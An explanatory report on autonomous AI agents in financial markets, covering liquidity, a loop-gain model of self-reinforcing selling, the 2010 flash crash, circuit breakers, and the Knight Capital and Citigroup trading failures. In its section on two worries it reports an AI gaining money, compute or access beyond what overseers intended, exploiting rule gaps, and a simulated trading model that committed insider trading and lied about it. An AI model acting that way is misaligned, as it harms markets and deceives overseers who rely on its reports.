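# Risks of AI acting on its own in financial markets and supply chains

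## What it means for an AI to trade, buy and improve itself without waiting for people

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Such agents can now buy and sell shares, order goods and components for a business, and do parts of the research that produces the next AI system. Software has helped with trading and stock-keeping for decades, but now one general-purpose system can attempt both of these jobs and AI research too, often faster than a person can check the work.

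An agent needs only three things to do any of this: an account, authority to act through it, and something to spend. A trading agent needs a brokerage account, standing permission to send orders, and cash or credit. A purchasing agent needs logins at suppliers, authority to commit its firm to pay, and a budget. An agent that does AI research needs access to a computing cluster, permission to change code and start experiments, and compute, meaning the processing power (and the chips that supply it) used to train and run AI systems. If an agent loses any one of the three, it stops. An agent can also turn one resource into another, since trading profits can be used to rent compute, and compute can run more copies of the agent.

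### Orders, prices and liquidity

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price on offer. The market price is usually the price of the most recent trade, so a share's price can move a long way without any news about the company.

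Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $9.90 and another 1,000 at $9.50. A market order to sell 500 shares goes through at $10.00 without moving the price. A market order to sell 3,000 uses up all the waiting buyers, and the last shares sell at $9.50, 5% lower. Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

Much of the market's liquidity comes from firms that buy on dips and sell on rebounds, earning a small fraction of a penny per share. When their data feeds seem to malfunction, these firms stop trading until they can work out what is wrong, according to a statement to the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. This is sensible for each firm, but it means that liquidity can disappear just when many others want to sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic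 Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that automated trading in general has improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

### Fixed rules, learned rules and language models

The simplest trading program follows a fixed rule, such as "sell 100 shares if the price falls 2% within a minute". A person writes the rule in a form that others can read. A fixed rule is enough even for high-frequency trading, which places orders within tiny fractions of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) treats this kind of trading as a subset of algorithmic trading.

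*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) traces the shift to newer programs that work out their own rules from data. One method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. The designer chooses the reward, such as profit, and the program finds a way to earn it that the designer may not fully understand. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called semi-autonomous systems of this sort "deep trading agents". Reuters reported his concern that a neural network could learn that amplifying an outside shock is profitable (*Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, 2024).

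A language model is trained on large amounts of text and becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or a connection to a broker. It can trade in a market without having practised there. It reads its instructions and whatever prices or news it can find, reasons about them in words, and acts.

At least in simulation, whether an AI learns by trial and error or reasons from text affects what it does. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, had AI investors decide whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even when everyone leaves. In between, the outcome depends on what the other investors do. Agents using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, all pulled out, even when the economy was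 strong. Leaving paid a small, certain amount, while staying in sometimes paid nothing, so each default during training lowered the value the algorithm gave to staying.

The language models never left when the economy was strong. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations of one another and acted differently. Their choices converged when each model received its own slightly noisy information about the economy, but the same change had no effect on the Q-learners. The game is very stylised and cannot be used to estimate how likely a real run is. The results do suggest that AI traders are too varied a group to have one typical failure.

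A much-repeated figure for how much trading already uses machine learning is probably wrong. Anand and colleagues, citing Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, say that trading "based on machine learning" makes up 60-70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. But The TRADE's *Beyond the Data*, using JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates, gives almost the same American range, 60-73%, for all algorithmic trading, including trading by fixed rules. Its European range is only 40-50%, which fits badly with the claim about other major markets.

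Hall had the impression in 2024 that many firms used machine learning mostly for supervised learning (fitting predictions to past examples with known answers) and not for neural networks, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst. The safer reading of these estimates is that software of some sort handles most US share trading. They don't show how much of that volume involves a learned model, let alone one that picks the trades.

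### Speed, aggressiveness and self-reinforcement

Three properties make autonomous action risky, and they are much worse together than apart.

How much an AI's speed matters depends on how many rounds of action it can complete before a person can notice a problem and step in. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), pointed first to "the ability for something to be done at pace" when she explained why agents bring new risks (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

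An agent's aggressiveness is the size of the order it places in response to a mispricing or shortage of a given size that it perceives. For example, two agents may both conclude that a share is 1% too expensive, but the more aggressive one sells 10,000 shares while the other sells 100.

An action is self-reinforcing when its result causes more of the same action. For example, a falling price triggers selling, which pushes the price down further, as happened in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

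A small model shows how the three combine. Say that each unit of action triggers g further units in the next round. The number g is the loop gain. One initial unit leads to g units, then g², then g³, and as long as g is below 1 the total settles at

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

At g = 0.5 the total is 2, so the loop doubles the original disturbance. At g = 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. From g = 1 upwards the sum has no limit, and the disturbance keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. There is little warning, because the total rises slowly when g is low and steeply as g nears 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total only to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

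The value of g depends on how aggressively programs trade and how liquid the market is. If selling $1 million of a share lowers its price by 0.1%, and programs respond to each 0.1% fall by selling another $500,000, then g is 0.5. It rises to 1 if the programs double their order sizes, or if liquidity halves so that the same $1 million sale lowers the price by 0.2%. Twenty agents that each sell $25,000 after a 0.1% fall also produce a g of 0.5, and forty produce a g of 1, even though no single order looks large.

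Whether anyone can intervene then depends on speed. Suppose g = 1.05, just above the threshold, so each round of selling is 5% larger than the last. With one round a second, the selling per round grows about 19-fold (1.05 to the power of 60) before a person who needs 60 seconds can react. If the first sale was $1 million, total sales by then are around $370 million. With one round a week, the same 19-fold growth takes more than a year, which leaves people time to meet and decide how to respond.

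Ordering along a supply chain usually happens at that slower pace. So does AI research done by AI, where a better system helps build a still better one, although each round could get shorter as the systems improve.

Real loops do not keep a constant g. Bargain hunters may arrive as a price falls and bring it down; liquidity providers may leave and push it up. So the model can't forecast a crash, but it's useful for seeing what each common safeguard does:

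- A pre-trade limit blocks any order above a set size, price or total exposure before it reaches the market. It caps aggressiveness, one account at a time, and so would miss the forty small sellers.
- A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when a price moves too far, which buys people time between rounds.
- A kill switch cancels one system's open orders and stops it sending more. It removes that system from the loop, if somebody presses it soon enough.
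- A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, which slows every round to human pace.

That last arrangement removes most of the appeal of agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that relying on it for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

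### Two separate worries

Discussions of autonomous AI in the economy often run together two worries that call for different remedies.

One risk is that many ordinary agents cause an accident together by reacting alike, even if none of them is especially capable or malfunctions. Human traders have long been prone to herding, where many take the same action at the same time, but Foucault and colleagues give reasons to expect more of it from AI: models learn from overlapping data, and financial institutions depend on a handful of outside suppliers for them. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee considered what happens as multiple agents respond to similar information across different institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Testing each agent alone would not reveal the danger, because it arises from how the agents behave as a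 group.

The other worry is that one capable system gains money, compute or access that its overseers did not mean it to have. It might do so because more resources help with almost any goal, or because exploiting a loophole technically satisfies its instructions. Foucault and colleagues warn that agents with a narrow aim such as profit may exploit gaps in the rules, and cite a simulation in which a language model acting as a stock trader engaged in insider trading and then lied about it. Circuit breakers do little here, since such a system could act slowly and never move a price. The controls that matter are those over its account and authority, along with some way to notice what it is doing.

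Within finance, the evidence is stronger for the accident, because far simpler programs have already taken part in market crashes. But the other risk is not purely hypothetical. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, refers to recent incidents that showed the difficulty of controlling "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". One system can also involve both risks. Hall's trading agent that learns to profit from shocks would be pursuing its reward in a way nobody intended, and the harm would come from everyone else's reactions.

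### How much autonomy firms have granted

The best recent numbers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for those 105. A firm can appear in more than one row.

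| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Human traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect this to last a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

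The sample is small and the firms described themselves, so the exact percentages deserve only moderate trust, but the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide for that to matter much. The exposure also goes beyond the 2%. Nearly half of the firms have agents that act within predefined rules, and these agents can still feed a loop if the rules are alike. The survey also covers only financial firms' own agents, not those that customers connected to their brokerage accounts in 2026.

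Firms' dependence on shared suppliers has grown faster than the autonomy of their AI systems. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Almost all full-survey respondents (94%) had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of the systems.

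## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading halts that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain either move. Ordinary trading programs were enough to cause this "flash crash" without AI. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint report by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the SEC, released that September.

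### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Someone who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains when the index falls. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The sequence below follows the joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. All times are Eastern.

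- At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that used up the order.
- High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
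- By 2:45:13 the fast traders were largely dealing with one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- At 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, then stopped trading for five seconds.
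- At 2:45:33 trading resumed. Prices steadied and soon began to climb, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

Some individual shares fell further than the market as a whole. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Because real buyers had withdrawn, some of these orders were filled by "stub quotes", placeholder bids that dealers had posted at absurdly low prices and never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

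### Volume, faster selling, more volume

Tying a program's sales to trading volume is normally a sensible precaution, since heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts to one another. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes how the volume from this "hot potato" trading made the program sell faster. The extra sales gave the fast traders more contracts to pass around, which raised volume again.

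As a rough calculation, suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading over the next minute. The program then sells another 9% of that volume, or 0.09m contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09m. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45, which is harmless. If m is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and the selling speeds up every minute, even if nobody's opinion of the companies has changed.

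The program's sales did so much damage before the pause because buyers were leaving at the same time. Each sale therefore moved the price further and set off more stop-loss orders. The program kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so volume alone did not bring the price down.

The crash did not require anyone to want it. The fund was hedging, and the fast traders were selling contracts they did not want to hold. Firms that normally supply liquidity stopped when prices looked wrong, as they tend to do. The same fund company had earlier made a sale of similar size using a mixture of human judgement and several programs, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

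### The dispute over causes

The CME objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also said that the orders were a genuine hedge and consistent with market practice. But the 9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that volume came from fast traders reacting to the program.

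Kirilenko, Kyle and their two co-authors had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts involved. They classified traders by their behaviour on the first three days, then examined how the same accounts traded during the crash. The fast traders' buying and selling kept the same second-by-second relationship to price changes as before, but this relationship changed for the slower market makers. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

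An early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both can be true, because a way of trading that is harmless on a calm day can do a lot of harm in a thin market. The official account of the E-mini market drew partly on this early version, so its agreement with the study shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Five years after the crash, US authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, accusing him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they would almost never trade. On 6 May the program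 changed its orders over 81,000 times, and they made up 20-29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted that he had contributed to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

Sarao's trading alone does not explain the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and the court found that he had successfully manipulated the same market on at least 11 other days, none of which is known for a crash. *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary from FindKnowDo, called the original claim that he caused the crash unsupported. Most plausibly, Sarao helped to thin out the market, and a large program that ignored price then sold into it.

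### The safeguards

US exchanges had created a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987, but it was not triggered on 6 May. The first level required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow was down about 9% at its worst. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the selling program started.

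*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the rule as the exchanges rewrote it in 2012. A computer compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close every second. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day.

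Price bands protect individual shares. For a large company, the band normally extends 5% either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and the share cannot trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

The CME's five-second trading pause, already in place in 2010, was the one safeguard that clearly worked on 6 May. It starts when a chain of stop orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a single reopening price. Five seconds is too short for most people to act, so the buying that resumed probably came from other programs.

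None of this replaces controls inside a firm, which could have capped the program's speed before its orders reached the exchange.

### March 2020

The new market-wide halts were first used at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the 7% rule stopped trading four times in ten days. The percentages below compare the S&P 500 with its previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
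| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. According to the MWCB Working Group, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices then became less volatile. The group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. The claim that they did no harm deserves less confidence, because the group consisted of the exchanges themselves, advised by large trading firms, and could not observe the same days without halts.

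According to the report, the CME did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call, about a minute after each trigger, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. The delays mattered little in March 2020, but they could matter more in an event like the flash crash, which took only 13 minutes from start to bottom and whose last and worst phase was much shorter.

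Price bands also paused trading at least once in over 28% of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq in March, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Pausing securities one at a time can make it hard for traders to value a fund, because some of the shares it holds may not be trading. This happened on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds.

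All these halts occurred during a slide driven by news, some of it overnight. A repeat of 2010, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, might never reach the 7% threshold, so the price bands and the CME's pause would have to contain it.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The main objection to trading halts is that they may cause the selling they are meant to stop, which researchers call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the theory. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares even though news keeps arriving. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, those who can't bear that risk sell early, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The drop makes a halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell.

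The team also looked at E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and that volatility rose faster close to it. This fits the theory, but trading is usually frantic anyway when the market has fallen 6% in a day, and it's hard to separate the fear of a halt from the fear of whatever caused the fall.

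The best-known case is China, which introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 that took effect when the index moved 5%. The halt was triggered on two of its first four days and then abolished. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares nearing their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger.

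Most of the American evidence suggests that traders do not rush to sell before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. As a trade body for exchanges, it has an interest in the answer, though its data covered individual trades and quotes. The MWCB Working Group argued that the index kept falling after the 7% halts and settled at levels unrelated to any trigger. That argument is weak, because selling after a halt is little evidence of whether people rushed to sell before it. The group's better example is 11 March, when the index fell by at most 6.07%, less than a percentage point short of the trigger.

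The disagreement may largely be about where to set the trigger. A 5% fall was not very unusual in China, whereas the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the working group's report. It fell only 4.4% even in the sell-off of 5 November 2026, according to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Chen advises setting wider triggers in more volatile markets. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility passes a set level. In its model, this weakens the pull because no fixed price triggers the halt.

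Trading on South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, halts for 20 minutes after an 8% fall. This happened six times before 2026 and eight more times by 29 July 2026, according to Yonhap's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which briefly suspends only program trading. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the sidecar had been triggered 43 times on the KOSPI by late July, but that shares often kept falling until the full halt. A magnet effect could explain this pattern, but so could bad news, and investors had real doubts about spending on AI. Either way, the sidecar's record is discouraging for proposals to halt only AI agents.

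### A market with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no shared circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. When the collateral behind such a purchase falls below a set limit, the exchange's software automatically sells the holding, or "liquidates" it. The sale lowers the price further, which pushes other traders' collateral below the limit.

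The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token that is supposed to be worth a dollar, fell to around 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance was valuing collateral at its own price, so customers who had pledged USDe there could lose their positions because of the local drop. Binance later paid compensation.

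The comparison with shares is imperfect because crypto traders can borrow far more against each dollar. A halt on one crypto exchange could also have moved the selling to the others, which is why US halts in share trading cover every exchange at once. But crypto exchanges had no agreed point at which all trading stopped while traders looked for a common price. The cascade ended only as the vulnerable positions ran out and buyers came back.

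### If the traders were learning agents

Much of this mechanism does not depend on how traders make decisions. A large sale uses up the waiting buy orders whether a fixed rule or a neural network sends it. A borrower who falls below the collateral limit has to sell, however capable the agent managing the account is. Exchange halts also apply to any kind of trader, because no order can trade while the market is closed.

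The speed of selling would be harder to predict with a learned program. Investigators could explain the 2010 program in a sentence because its 9% target was an explicit instruction. A learned program might sell faster as volume rises without anyone having written such a rule, and its owner might find out only when the market was thin. Herding could also make learning agents all stop buying at the same price, whereas human-designed programs with different limits would stop one by one.

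The magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as prices near a halt trigger, is the problem most likely to get worse. Because the triggers are public and exact, an agent rewarded for profit could learn to sell at a 6% fall rather than risk being unable to sell when trading halts at 7%. It could just as well learn to wait and buy cheaply when trading reopens, which would steady the market. It would have little real data to learn from, since US market-wide halts happened on only five days between 1988 and 2020. It would have to learn mostly from simulations, so its behaviour near a real trigger would depend on what the designers of those simulations had assumed about other traders.

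## Knight Capital, 2012: a firm that could not stop its own program

Trading halts can steady a market but do little for a firm whose own software has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order issued by the regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

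### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight's order router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

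In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange to launch a program for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the yes/no flag that had once activated that function. A technician installed the new code in stages but missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

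Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but could not pass this on to SMARS. The faulty code received 212 parent orders and produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

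Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account holding them collected unmatched trades from several sources. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent update is a natural response to a new problem, but it allowed further customer orders to trigger Power Peg on those servers too.

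By the end, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) a net $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped, because it starts only when the whole index falls, and Knight was buying about as much as it was selling.

### What each minute cost

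Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, but it probably lost less than that in the early minutes. Knight's buying pushed prices up, and it later had to sell at lower prices. Its short selling pushed prices down, and it later had to buy the shares back at higher prices. If prices move in proportion to the size of a position, doubling the position doubles both the number of shares and the loss on each, so the total loss is four times as large. The table shows the losses calculated both ways, at a constant rate and in proportion to the square of the position, assuming that positions grew at a steady pace.

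| Knight stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if it grows with the square of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million | $6 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

On either version, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million or more. The firm also probably lost less per minute early on, because the attempted fix put the faulty code on more servers partway through.

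Knight's $2 million cap on the account where the positions piled up could have stopped the program much sooner, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. At the average pace, the program would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even a $100 million cap would have stopped it in about 40 seconds.

Without an automatic stop, somebody had to decide to disconnect SMARS, and Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to do so. Hesitating was understandable, because disconnecting would have interrupted genuine customer orders and nobody yet knew what the positions were. But even if staff had seen only a 10% chance of a serious error, one losing $10 million a minute, the expected cost of waiting would have been $1 million a minute, which is a good argument for disconnecting first and investigating afterwards.

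### Limits that only the broker can change

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule, also called Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Only members of an exchange can send orders to it directly. Everyone else trades through a member, so the rule makes that broker the gatekeeper. According to the full text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

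- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates.

The total amount traded matters most in a case like Knight's. Its average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of them through.

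The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with limited exceptions. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly. Nobody else may adjust them during the day, so customers can't raise their own limits when they are about to reach them. The broker can use software from an exchange or an outside vendor, as long as the vendor is independent of the customer.

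The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed.

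Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The faulty program had lost about that much in 70 seconds, so the penalty can't have added much to Knight's existing incentive.

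The rule also lets each broker choose its own limits using reasonable business judgement. *Market Access Rule*, a document from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds among the failings its examiners find. The rule does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the program that sold E-minis in the flash crash.

### Testing, alerts and the legal kill switch

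The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed rules for firms that use algorithmic trading, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Before launching or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and get approval from someone designated by senior management. The firm must also limit the number of securities the algorithm can trade, the size of its orders and positions, and the number of venues it can use. Every year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

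Once the algorithm is trading, the regulation requires price and size limits much like the American ones, plus a cap on the number of messages it sends. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on. The throttle is the control best suited to Knight's fault, because it can stop a malfunctioning program before anyone has worked out the cause.

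Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 in those five seconds. The regulation requires the people who receive the alert to act "as soon as possible" but sets no specific deadline.

The regulation requires a firm to have "kill functionality", meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To do this selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a kill switch pressed after 45 minutes would still have left Knight with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Cancelling orders also does not stop a program from sending new ones. A separate article requires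 the firm to be able to shut down the program itself without causing disorderly trading. The American rule does not require a kill switch.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years after Knight's failure, Citigroup accidentally sold $1.4 billion of shares even though it had many of these controls in place. Two UK regulators fined the bank's London arm and published detailed accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

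On a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the system built a $444 billion basket.

The trader checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. That field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields displayed the true value. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which traders cannot override, and they removed the largest orders. The rest were "soft" warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once. The trader then clicked OK on a final box that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

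The $444 billion then divided up as follows.

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Nothing (sold in parts of 283 orders) | – | $1.4 billion |

The shares sold were only 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage would probably have been far worse if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the whole day. Selling slowly gave people 14 minutes to notice the mistake, whereas Knight's program traded as fast as it could.

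The desk that normally monitored such trades was on scheduled leave. The desk covering for it did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders, because it was busy calling other desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had dropped. Another team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trading had stopped. The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

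A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the bank never introduced it in London. Knight had made a similar mistake, since one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies while SMARS had none. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them. It had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls.

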